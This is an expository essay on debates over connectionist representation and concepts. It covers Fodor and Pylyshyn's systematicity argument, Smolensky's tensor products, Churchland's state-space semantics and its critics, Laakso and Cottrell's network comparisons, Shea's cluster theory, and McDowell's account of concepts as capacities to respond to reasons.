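In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this feature of thought systematicity. A tourist relying on a phrase book, by contrast, may well be able to ask for the station but not for the bus stop. Reasoning is systematic too, since a person who infers that it is cold from "it is cold and wet" will also infer this from "it is cold and wet and windy".

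A system of symbols explains fairly easily why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought contains one symbol for John, another for loving and another for Mary, she only has to rearrange them to form the second. This explanation requires the symbols to be present as parts whenever she has the thought, and the points in Churchland's spaces don't seem to have such parts. In Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, for example, no part of the hidden pattern for "Dogs have fur" stood for dogs.

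Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that an engineer could train a network on both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But the engineer could as easily train it on only one, so the general design doesn't explain why anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. The engineer could also build a network whose patterns have symbols as parts. They argued that such a network merely implements a symbol system, much as transistors implement a word processor, and that connectionism is then no longer a rival theory of thinking. Either result would be a problem for Churchland, who wanted to replace sentence-like representations, not explain how the brain runs them.

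Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that not all thinkers are systematic. We would readily say that some animals think a lion wants to eat them, but we have no reason to believe they could think that they want to eat the lion.

The philosopher Gareth Evans had already set a similar requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which McDowell prepared for publication after Evans's death. According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that John is happy, and who knows what it is to be sad, must also be able to think that John is sad. If she can think of Mary, she must be able to think that Mary is happy. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds and explained it by inner symbols, whereas Evans made it a condition on having concepts and didn't require symbols. He described the thought that John is happy as the joint exercise of two abilities, the ability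 to think of John and the ability to think of something as happy. The cat-sorting network fails Evans's condition whatever its internal structure, because it responds to cats in pictures but can't hope that a cat will stay or doubt that cats can swim.

### Smolensky's product of vectors

The American cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that a network can have constituents without copying a symbol system. His tensor product method, which he published in full in 1990, produces patterns from which constituents can be recovered, even though no constituent has its own units.

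Let John be the vector (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). Loving has two roles, and each role gets a vector as well, (0.6, 0.8) for the one who loves and (0.8, −0.6) for the one whom he or she loves. To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers, and it then adds the results:

- John as the one who loves: (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
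- Mary as the one he loves: (3 × 0.8, 3 × −0.6, 1 × 0.8, 1 × −0.6) = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)
- John loves Mary: (3, −1, 2, 1)

The same procedure gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) for "Mary loves John". All four units help to represent both people, so no unit represents John alone, but a later layer can recover his vector. To recover the one who loves from (3, −1, 2, 1), the layer takes the dot product of each pair, (3, −1) and (2, 1), with the vector for that role, (0.6, 0.8). This gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for John. The other role vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The answers are exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

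Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that when the network represents that John loves Mary, it contains only the four sums, and John's vector can't cause anything because it isn't there. This seems too strict, because a later unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on the first two connections receives the first number in the lover's vector, whoever is loved, so information about the lover does have effects.

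The demand for an explanation is harder to meet. Smolensky chose the role vectors himself, and a network that learns by error correction may never arrive at anything similar. But a programmer can also write a symbol system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either. How systematically a trained network behaves is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it directly.

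### What the dimensions stand for

According to Churchland's state-space semantics, a state's content depends on its position in an activation space relative to other positions. One of his examples was a three-dimensional space for faces, although he thought our own probably has at least twenty dimensions. Each dimension corresponds to a feature such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. Fodor and Lepore first attacked the theory in their book *Holism* (1992), then restated and extended the attack in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999).

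Fodor and Lepore asked what determines which features the dimensions stand for. If one dimension stood for the person's weight instead of the width of the nose, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. We can locate apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, but we could also locate red in a space of fruits. Things are always similar in some respect, and the space alone doesn't determine which respect is relevant. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland overlooked the problem because he assumed that all dimensions are sensory, which they considered an implausible return to old-fashioned empiricism.

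The dimensions also need content. Suppose the concept of a dog is a position on dimensions such as furriness and size. Furriness can't then get its content from its connection with dogs, because the account would be circular, and locating furriness in a further space only adds more dimensions to explain. Churchland could reply that the furriness dimension is about fur because fur causes activity along it. But if causation can give the dimension its content, it is unclear why it couldn't do the same for the concept of a dog. The concept could then get its content directly from dogs, and its position in the space would contribute nothing to that content.

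They also worried about collateral information, which is what a person believes about a thing beyond what belongs to her concept of it. Someone who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara presumably shares the concept of Nebraska with someone who has never heard of Guadalajara. But if somebody thinks that rocks are fairly animate, and about as abstract as numbers, we may doubt that he means by "rock" what we mean. At some point, differences in belief become differences in concept, and the geometry doesn't show where. If every belief counts, the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others, a view called semantic holism. Learning about Guadalajara would then slightly change a person's concept of a dog.

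Churchland's natural answer is that two people's concepts only need to be similar. Fodor and Lepore thought similarity is too weak for a theory of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is only comatose. Cats are similar to leopards, and leopards are similar to explosions in being dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may not want the imitation.

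The diamond example is weaker than it looks, because a woman who wants a diamond and believes that the ring has one uses her own concept both times, and that concept can be the same region of her activation space. Similarity has to replace identity only when we compare different people, or one person at different times, and in those cases rough agreement is often all we get. Truth is a more serious problem, because Churchland still has to explain how a region that merely resembles other people's regions comes to apply to the dead and not to the comatose.

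### Comparing networks by their distances

Fodor and Lepore also thought that nobody could establish whether two people's spaces were similar, since no two people have the same neurons or, presumably, the same dimensions. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), by the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell, proposed a way to do it. Both were at Churchland's university in San Diego. They agreed that points get their meaning from their relations to other points, and suggested comparing the distances between points and ignoring the dimensions.

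The toy network with two middle units put the cat at (0.9, 0.1), the dog at (0.8, 0.2) and the car at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that another network has three middle units and puts the cat at (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), the dog at (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the car at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The distances are:

| Pair | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 | √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14 |
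| Cat and car | √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 | √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0²) ≈ 1.13 |
| Dog and car | √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99 | √(0.7² + 0.7² + 0²) ≈ 0.99 |

The two networks have little in common unit by unit. The first unit is high for cats in one and low in the other, and the third unit has no counterpart, yet the distances between points are the same in both networks. Laakso and Cottrell's method lists the distances for each network and calculates the correlation between the lists, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if all the distances in one network were twice as long, or if we rotated or shifted its arrangement of points.

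Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had 61 readings of light at different wavelengths. In the first experiment they kept 12 of the readings and created four encodings of the samples, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- Real: 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- Binary: 96 ones and zeros, with eight for each reading.
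- Gaussian: five units for each reading, with a bump of activity around its value.
- Sequential: three units for the digits of the sample's place in the list, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then presented all 627 samples, recorded the hidden patterns, and calculated the distance between every pair of patterns, which gave 196,251 distances per network.

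Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8 as long as neither encoding was sequential. The second result is less impressive because those three encodings were already alike. Distances between the real inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with distances between the gaussian inputs, which surprised the researchers, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The sequential encoding provides the best test because it had almost nothing in common with the other three, and networks that used it resembled the others somewhat less.

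In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. They used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units didn't learn the task. The average correlations for the others were as follows:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units (3 to 10) | 0.934 | 0.934 |
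| Ten networks with 5 hidden units and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layers and their own inputs (3 to 10 hidden units) | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The networks had therefore not just copied their inputs, and the number of hidden units hardly mattered. This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange the same samples in the same way. The evidence that networks with different senses can do so is much weaker, because the correlation between networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential one was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought that reduced training was the likely cause, but the same training had brought networks with a shared encoding to 0.93.

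Neuroscientists later took up a similar idea. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) also compared tables of distances, so that they could compare brain recordings with computer models without first matching each model unit to a recording channel. Researchers now apply many such measures to large networks, although according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* they are still working out what it means for two systems to be alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead researchers about a system's mechanism.

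### Limes, lemons and bricks

Points in two networks can be the same distances apart and still be about different things. Suppose another network sorts pictures of limes, lemons and bricks, and puts a lime at (0.9, 0.1), a lemon at (0.8, 0.2) and a brick at (0.1, 0.9). These are the positions of the cat, the dog and the car in the toy network. If geometry alone fixed content, the point for limes would mean *cat*. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this result because they pair the points by their inputs. They compare the point for sample 345 in one network with the point for sample 345 in another, so they must first know which sample produced which point.

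The sequential networks are close to a real case of the problem. They received no information about light, only each sample's place in a list. They could sort the samples because the list was in order of colour, reds first, then yellows. In the first experiment, their hidden layers still somewhat resembled those of networks that did receive light readings. It is not obvious that such a network has a concept of red rather than a concept of an early place in the list.

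Churchland regarded Laakso and Cottrell's work as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. In a 1998 paper, he imagined two networks that recognise the faces of four families. In each network, the prototypes for the families form the corners of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, the corresponding corners can count as having similar content, even if the solids are oriented differently. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes the theory of content that Churchland drew from this. On this theory, a point has its content because of its position relative to all the other contentful points and its causal relations to stable, objective features of the world. The causal relations would prevent the point for limes from meaning *cat*, but they also bring back the question of why causal relations wouldn't be enough by themselves.

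Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of confusing neural space with semantic space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas a dimension of a semantic space is a feature such as furriness. At best, they argued, Churchland had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compared this to explaining how a wooden piece and a plastic piece can both be pawns, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. They doubted that he had explained even this much, because a pattern of activity that makes an animal with a small brain flee might not have that function if the same neurons were part of a larger brain.

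Sellars had used chess to explain how thoughts could be brain processes, and the comparison with pawns helps Churchland a little. A piece is a pawn because of its role in the game, and a point's relations to other points could be part of its role. But the shape formed by the points leaves out much of what a thought does, including most of what follows from it.

Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that a supporter of Churchland cannot use the experiments to answer the worry about collateral information. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same labels for the same set of samples, so the experiments did not test whether the method can handle differences in belief. Shea reports that Calvo Garzón expects networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, to arrange their points differently.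 James Garson gives an example in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so if everything they know affects the pattern, their patterns for the concept *grandmother* will be far apart, yet they understand each other perfectly well when they use the word.

Calvo Garzón (1999) had also argued, in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, that the similarity between two networks is compatible with more than one translation between them. The argument adapts one by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing the word *gavagai* whenever a rabbit runs past. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so the linguist can't tell from these occasions which of them the word refers to.

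### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea thinks the debate went wrong because people assumed that each unit in a hidden layer stands for a feature. He proposes that clusters carry the content. A cluster is a group of points that lie close to each other and relatively far from the rest, like the points produced by mine echoes in the trained sonar network. Networks of different sizes can have the same clusters, and adding a unit does not add a feature.

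Shea ascribes content to clusters to explain how a network gets new cases right. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to turn English spelling into speech sounds, only had to produce the individual sounds, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although neither was in the input. Suppose a new case falls into an existing cluster because it shares a property with the training cases there. According to Shea, if that property matters to whether an output is correct and sets the cluster's cases apart from those in other clusters, we can explain the network's success only by taking the cluster to represent it.

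Shea's conditions exclude some networks. In a well-known story that the researchers involved never published, a network learned to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed completely on a new batch. All the photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and all those without in the afternoon, so the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Its clusters don't explain any success with new tanks, so under these conditions they would not represent tanks. The sequential colour networks are harder to judge, because they would probably sort unfamiliar samples correctly, but only as long as somebody kept the list in order of colour.

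This theory has a clear account of error. If a cluster represents red and an orange sample falls into it, the network has misrepresented the sample as red. The theory also distinguishes limes from cats, because limes produced the points in one network and cats produced those in the other. The arrangement of the clusters relative to each other is not part of their content, so two networks can share content even if they arrange their clusters differently. Shea therefore considers a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test sufficient but not necessary for shared content between networks trained on the same task.

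The theory gives geometry a much smaller role than Churchland wanted. The geometry identifies the carriers of content, but the training cases and the task determine their content. Shea suspects that Churchland would be uncomfortable with this. The task also depends on an engineer's decision about what the outputs stand for, and Shea accepts that the content of the hidden clusters is only derived from this decision. For animals, he suggests that purposes produced by natural selection could replace the engineer's.

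A cluster represents only that the thing in front of the system has a certain property, and it has no separate parts for the thing and the property. Shea grants that his account does not extend to conceptual representation. A cluster for red is not yet a concept of red by the standards of Evans or of Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Maps of whole domains

Churchland gave geometry a larger role again in *Plato's Camera* (2012). He held that years of learning shape an activation space into a map of an objective domain, such as colours, faces or kinds of animal, in which distances correspond to real similarities. A point has its content because the whole map fits the structure of the domain. Similarly, if the dots and lines on a road map without names fit only one region, each dot stands for a particular town. The senses activate a point in the space, much as a navigation screen marks the car's position.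 Churchland rejected the view that each concept gets its content separately, from whatever regularly causes it.

This partly solves the problem of the limes and lemons. Lime, lemon and brick can easily match cat, dog and car, because three points have only three distances between them. Fifty points have 1,225, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if fifty fruits and building materials resembled one another, pair by pair, exactly as fifty animals and vehicles do. The larger and more irregular the map, the fewer domains it fits. Townsend (2023) discusses such accounts under the name of structural resemblance and extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate them.

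But some domains, such as temperature, weight and loudness, each form a simple line from low to high, so a map of one can fit the others, no matter how many points it has. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had made a more general objection to Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if any relation between things is allowed, we can find any given structure in every collection with enough members.

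Churchland can answer that only objective similarities count, but things are objectively similar in many respects, so Fodor and Lepore can again ask which respects matter. A whale is close to a tuna in shape and close to a cow in ancestry. If a child's map has whales next to tuna, it may be a poor map of ancestry or a good map of shape, and we can't tell which from the distances on it.

This also affects how well the theory explains misrepresentation. If a fox at dusk activates a person's point for cats, the theory can count this as an error, because the point's place on the map makes it the point for cats regardless of what activates it. That is an advantage over the view that a state means whatever causes it. The theory has more trouble explaining how a whole map can be wrong. If a map represents the domain it fits best, a child with very confused ideas about animals has an accurate map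 of something else, if anything, and isn't mistaken about animals.

In a better version, causes would determine which domain a map represents, and the map's structure would determine what each point represents within that domain. The child's map is about animals because she built it from meeting animals and hearing about them, so it can be inaccurate and still be about animals. This is compatible with Churchland's 1998 formula. It also gives him a partial answer to Fodor and Lepore, since the causes that connect a whole map with animals need not be enough to connect each point with one kind of animal.

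We can't say that the child's map puts the whale in the wrong place until we know what the map is for. The position is wrong if she uses it to work out how whales breathe, but right if she only wants to know what one looks like. Shea judges correctness by the task a network has learned. Churchland could judge it by how well the map guides the child's behaviour, but a map can guide people well and still misrepresent distances, as most underground railway maps do.

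## McDowell's account of concepts as capacities to respond to reasons, 1985–2013

McDowell judges thoughts by what a person ought to think or do given her reasons, not by the task they serve or the behaviour they guide. He argues that a description of causal mechanisms leaves out this standard.

### Explaining by what someone ought to think

In *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism* (1985), McDowell built on the work of Donald Davidson. Anomalous monism is Davidson's view that every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Davidson thought that rationality is constitutive of the mental. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains, this means that nothing counts as a mind unless it meets certain rational standards. To work out what somebody believes, we have to look for an interpretation on which most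 of her beliefs make sense together, a requirement that doesn't apply when a physicist measures the temperatures of rocks.

McDowell used this idea to distinguish two kinds of explanation. An explanation by reasons makes a belief or an action intelligible by showing that it is what it rationally ought to be, or close to it. An explanation of the other kind shows that an event is an instance of what generally tends to happen. Suppose a woman knows that the last bus leaves at eleven and that it is now half past. If she concludes that she has missed it, her knowledge explains her conclusion because the conclusion follows from it. If she walks to the stop to catch it anyway, with both facts in mind, a psychologist might count her as an exception to a law about how people think. But we would also say that she has made a mistake, which we would not say of a planet that left its predicted orbit.

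Churchland had treated the inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q* as a law about believers, like the laws of physics. On McDowell's view, the inference explains people's beliefs because *q* follows from the premises, and a believer ought to see that it does.

A functionalist could try to build this standard into the causal roles. The American philosopher Brian Loar had proposed that states count as beliefs only if they tend to cause one another in patterns that mirror logical relations. McDowell objected that such a theory captures at most a list of rational requirements, and that the ideal of rationality is not the same as any list. People sometimes discover that a reason they thought was good is a poor one, and they correct the list. Specifying which states cause which others doesn't settle whether they ought to.

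The objection is more convincing for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Nobody has a complete list of what counts as good evidence or as a kind thing to do, but the requirements of elementary logic are easy to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak reading of Davidson's claim, on which having a mind requires only very basic logical and conceptual consistency, from a strong one that requires as much agreement as possible with the interpreter's own beliefs and values. A functionalist might well be able to list everything the weak reading requires. Jackman argues in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws* that Davidson's case is plausible only because it fails to distinguish two ways of understanding the ideal of rationality.

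The standard also cannot be entirely separate from what people do. We could not interpret anyone if nobody ever thought as they should, so a causal theory could describe many of the same patterns. McDowell can accept this, but he thinks someone who could predict the woman's conclusion about the bus from causal patterns alone, without seeing that it follows, would not yet understand it as a conclusion.

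### Between the Given and coherence

*Mind and World* (1994), which McDowell first gave as lectures in Oxford in 1991, extends the argument from belief to perception. It asks how thinking can be about the world at all, a question that comes before the sceptic's question whether we know anything. McDowell summarized his answer in a lecture in Münster in 1999, and Willaschek (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, published it with his replies to critics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

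1. A thought about the world is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is, so thinking must answer to something outside itself.
2. The world affects our thinking through experience, so experience must be able to give us reasons for beliefs.
3. If experience were only an effect of the world on the senses, it could cause beliefs but not justify them.
4. If only beliefs could justify beliefs, experience would justify nothing, and the world would have no rational influence on what we think.
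5. Experience must therefore have conceptual content already, before we judge anything.

The third step is Sellars's attack on the Given. McDowell adds that a bare impact on the senses could at most excuse a belief. If a tornado carries a banished man back into the country, nobody can blame him for being there, but he still has no right to be there. Similarly, if light striking my retina simply produced a belief in me, the belief would not be my fault, but I would have no reason for it.

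The fourth step concerns Davidson, who agreed that bare sensations justify nothing and concluded that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". This is a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. McDowell thought it left thinking unconstrained by the world, spinning without friction. Davidson could answer with his argument that anyone we can interpret at all must have mostly true beliefs. On this view, even a brain in a vat, which gets all its signals from a computer, would have mostly true beliefs about its electronic surroundings. McDowell replied that this only makes us unsure what our beliefs are about.

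In *Critical Notice*, a long review of the book, Pietroski (1996) argues that McDowell dismissed Davidson too quickly. If having thoughts consists in being interpretable, and interpretation connects a thinker's words with things around her, then a thinker is already in contact with the world. McDowell's main complaint in Münster was that Davidson doesn't explain why the second step seems so obviously right. That is a reason to look for another view, but it doesn't prove that Davidson's is false.

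### Concepts at work in seeing

Suppose a woman looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. She could also judge that it is raining, and McDowell proposes that the capacities she would use in judging this are already at work in her seeing it. She exercises them when she judges, and is responsible for the result, but in experience the world brings them into operation whether she likes it or not. He therefore says that experience "actualizes" them.

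The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates the difference. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, but she doesn't have to believe it. Her experience conflicts with her belief, which would be hard to understand if the experience did not present the lines as being a certain way.

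Judgement comes first in this account because McDowell follows Kant in treating it as a free act of making up one's mind. A person with concepts has a standing obligation to ask whether the connections she relies on are good ones. If the woman learns that her neighbour has been washing the windows, she should stop treating wet glass as a sign of rain. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, explains that McDowell also requires a person to be able to offer her experience as a reason, if only by saying "because it looks that way". She must also have some grasp that she moves through the world with one point of view on it, and that what she sees contributes to a larger picture.

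Gareth Evans had held that perception supplies information with non-conceptual content, and that we apply concepts to it when we judge. One argument for this is that experience is more fine-grained than our concepts. A person can tell apart hundreds of neighbouring shades on a paint chart, but she has words for only a few dozen of them. McDowell answered that she can think of any of them as "that shade" while she is looking at it. He required this ability to last at least a short time after the sample has gone, since otherwise it would hardly be a capacity at all. Sean Kelly objected in 2001 that people can often tell two shades apart side by side, yet cannot say a few seconds later which of the two they are being shown. McDowell could drop the requirement, but then it becomes less clear what makes "that shade" a concept and not just a way of pointing.

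A second argument concerns reasons. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed that an experience with non-conceptual content can make it rational to judge that something is square, because in normal conditions such experiences occur when the thing is square. McDowell replied that this shows only that the judgement is likely to be true. There are excellent reasons for the angle at which a skilled cyclist leans into a bend, but they are not *her* reasons, since she may not know them. Pietroski suggests that people who can state their reasons for many judgements may also have reasons for others that they cannot state. McDowell can accommodate most such cases because he requires people to say very little about their reasons. A man who recognises his sister in a crowd cannot list the features he went by, but he can say that it looks like her. But this answer tells us very little more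 than Peacocke's account does.

McDowell also holds that when we see things as they are, we take in a fact, and that the world consists of facts that we can think. He takes his notion of a thought from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who counted two thoughts as different if a rational person could accept one and doubt the other. If Fido is also called Rex, someone who doesn't know this could accept that Fido barks and doubt that Rex barks. These are two different thoughts about one barking dog. Pietroski therefore doubts that we passively take in anything as finely divided as Frege's thoughts.

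Koons (2004), in *Disenchanting the World*, considers two possible accounts of what makes an experience conceptual. The first is its relations to the person's other beliefs and skills. People with different concepts would then give the same sensation a different significance. Koons borrows an example from Churchland, who imagined a society that feels high and low "caloric pressure" where we feel hot and cold. The sensation doesn't determine which set of concepts to use, so McDowell seems no better off than Davidson. The second is that conceptual content belongs to the sensation in itself, but Koons considers that a magical property, especially if trees and tables are supposed to have it too.

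McDowell would choose the first possibility and deny that it cuts us off from the world. In Münster he used the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship while staying afloat in it. We can never compare our concepts with a world we have not yet conceived in any way, but we can use some of them to test others. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool seemed to produce heat without limit, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal. This experience gave people a reason to change their concepts, although they needed other concepts to describe it.

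Koons prefers Sellars's two-part account of words. The word "blue" is both a trained response to blue things and a step in inferences, so it connects a child's reasoning with her surroundings. This account has the advantage of not requiring sensation to have conceptual content. But the connection with blue things is still causal, and McDowell would ask how it can give her a reason.

### Second nature and bald naturalism

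If experience is both a natural event and a source of reasons, reasons must be able to belong to nature. McDowell thinks this looks impossible because modern science has encouraged people to equate nature with what falls under natural laws. Two of the three responses he distinguishes are bald naturalism and "rampant platonism". Bald naturalists accept the equation and try to use the concepts of natural science to reconstruct whatever is worth keeping in our talk of reasons. Pietroski points out that McDowell ignores the eliminativist, who agrees with him that the reconstruction fails but concludes that we should drop the talk of reasons. Rampant platonists take reasons to form a realm independent of anything human, which makes it a mystery how we find out about them.

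McDowell himself rejects the equation. He takes his model from Aristotle's ethics, in which a good upbringing enables people to recognise what a situation requires. A small child may laugh when a friend falls over, but in time she learns to see the friend's embarrassment as a reason not to. She can now respond to something she previously missed, though nothing supernatural has happened to her. McDowell thinks we learn to respond to reasons in general this way, mainly by learning a language, which he describes as a store of accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what. The resulting habits of thought are a second nature. They are natural because human beings are born with the potential to develop them, even though we explain them by reasons rather than laws.

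In the replies that Willaschek published, McDowell granted that a dog that has learned to roll over on command also has a second nature, so second nature alone doesn't distinguish creatures with reasons. He also granted that natural laws are a poor fit even for much ordinary animal behaviour, and that in *Mind and World* he may have made bald naturalism into a straw man by considering only a deterministic kind. He still thought that explanation by reasons differs from every kind of explanation in natural science. But if scientific explanation includes more than subsuming events under laws, contrasting reasons with laws cannot establish this difference. His case then depends largely on his 1985 argument that reasons involve an ideal and not just a pattern.

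It also remains unclear how reasons and laws fit together in one person. McDowell admitted that natural law plausibly governs the machinery that enables us to think, and that anyone who denies that it governs everything needs to say more about how the two are related. McKay (2014), in a doctoral thesis at Belfast, finds an inconsistency in McDowell's criticism of anomalous monism and traces it to McDowell's common-sense view that thoughts have effects in the physical world. Pietroski suggests that beliefs and desires might figure in laws that hold only when other things are equal. He wonders whether McDowell would then differ from a bald naturalist only in his reluctance to construct theories.

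### The frog and its eye

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded signals from nerve fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain, and found that some respond best to small dark objects moving through the frog's view. Such an object is often a fly, so it is natural to say that these fibres tell the brain a fly is nearby.

McDowell discussed the frog example in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), which replies to Daniel Dennett's attempt to explain experience through the information available to certain parts of the brain. McDowell pointed out that the eye doesn't literally tell the brain anything, because the brain could not understand it. The frog sees the fly, whereas its eye and brain pass on signals that enable it to see. He therefore distinguished two kinds of explanation. An enabling explanation describes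 the fibres and signals that make the frog able to perceive flies. A constitutive explanation states what perceiving a fly consists in, and refers to the frog as an animal that needs to find food in its environment. Similarly, a doctor can explain how our lungs and vocal cords enable us to make promises without explaining what a promise is.

Scientists who study the eye describe its signals as carrying messages about flies. McDowell did not want them to stop, and he accepted that they might need such descriptions to explain the mechanism. But he called the content they ascribe to it "as if" content. On this view, the fibre acts as if it were reporting a fly, as a thermostat acts as if it thought the room was cold. By the same reasoning, a hidden unit that responds to whiskers would represent them only in the "as if" sense.

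A critic could reasonably object that if scientists need these contents to explain success and failure, the contents are as real as anything else a theory refers to. For example, when a frog snaps at a moving scrap of black card, we can say that the fibres misrepresented the card as a fly. McDowell can reply that the frog made the mistake, since it may go hungry as a result and its fibres have nothing at stake. This reply depends on his view that only whole creatures perceive, which someone who accepts Shea's account of clusters has no reason to grant at the outset. The distinction between the two questions is easier to accept, since we can often know how a mechanism works without knowing what it enables a creature to do.

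### Animals, infants and people who do not acquire reasons

The frog example implies that perceiving doesn't require concepts. Many readers of *Mind and World* had thought McDowell believed it did, because the book reserves "experience" for creatures with conceptual capacities. In replies collected by Tumulty, McDowell said that a dog obviously sees objects, such as its prey, and not only patches of colour, and that it responds to objective reality. But he said it can't make up its mind in the light of reasons, and that it copes with problems and opportunities in an environment without having a view of the world.

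Tumulty distinguishes three ways of ascribing content in McDowell's work:

| Subject | What McDowell allows us to ascribe |
|---|---|
| Thermometers and parts of an animal | "As if" content only |
| Frogs, dogs and infants | Genuine awareness, though our words do not capture how things are for the creature |
| People who can assess reasons | Genuine content, in words the subject could use to express it |

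Evans's account is simpler in that it lets people and animals share perceptual information, to which people add concepts. This fits the many similarities between human and animal eyes and brains. McDowell denies that human perception divides into a shared part and an addition, and holds that having concepts changes perception itself. The similarities between brains do not refute him, because they belong to the enabling explanation. Similar behaviour is more of a problem for him, since a toddler and a dog may look for a lost ball in much the same way.

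Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, discusses a stronger case, the psychologist Michael Tomasello's claim that infants and apes can represent situations that are not in front of them and work out which action would have the best result. Bakhurst thinks McDowell can accept this, because McDowell sets a higher standard for thinking that includes self-consciousness and a whole network of concepts. The disagreement is then partly about what to call a concept. But the more problem-solving McDowell grants to apes, the less he can appeal to ordinary intelligent behaviour as evidence of conceptual capacities. That leaves the ability to ask whether a reason is a good one as what sets these capacities apart.

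The account has an uncomfortable consequence for some human beings. Tumulty considers a girl with a lasting intellectual impairment who drags her mother into the room where her brother is misbehaving. Her family say that she knows he is there and wants to get him into trouble, and they enjoy her triumph with her. Tumulty concludes that if the girl will never be able to assess reasons, McDowell must describe her perception as he describes an animal's, as genuine awareness that our words do not fully capture.

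Tumulty softens this by distinguishing two ways of belonging to human life. The girl takes part in human relationships and responds to their patterns, though she could not recognise or maintain them alone. Tumulty also warns against drawing conclusions about moral status from this. The girl does seem to understand what can be seen from where, which is part of what McDowell requires for experience. He has no separate category for someone who acquires some of these abilities but never the rest.

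### How a child comes to have reasons

Most children acquire concepts. According to *Mind and World*, human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers by learning a language. But if a child needs concepts to understand her teachers, it is hard to see how they could teach her the first ones. Sellars had the same difficulty with his account of how infant habits become knowledge.

Pietroski complains that McDowell says nothing informative about how a child enters the space of reasons. McDowell says that she enters it by learning a language, but he takes a language to be a store of wisdom about reasons, so the explanation is nearly circular. Pietroski also suggests that the ability to reason might develop mainly because of our genes, as the bodily changes of adolescence do, with upbringing as little more than a necessary condition. McDowell made the same comparison in Münster, but only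 to show that there is nothing supernatural about acquiring reason. Bakhurst quotes McDowell's answer to people who ask for a theory of second nature. McDowell meant the phrase as a reminder of something obvious, and thought that anyone who demanded a theory had missed the point.

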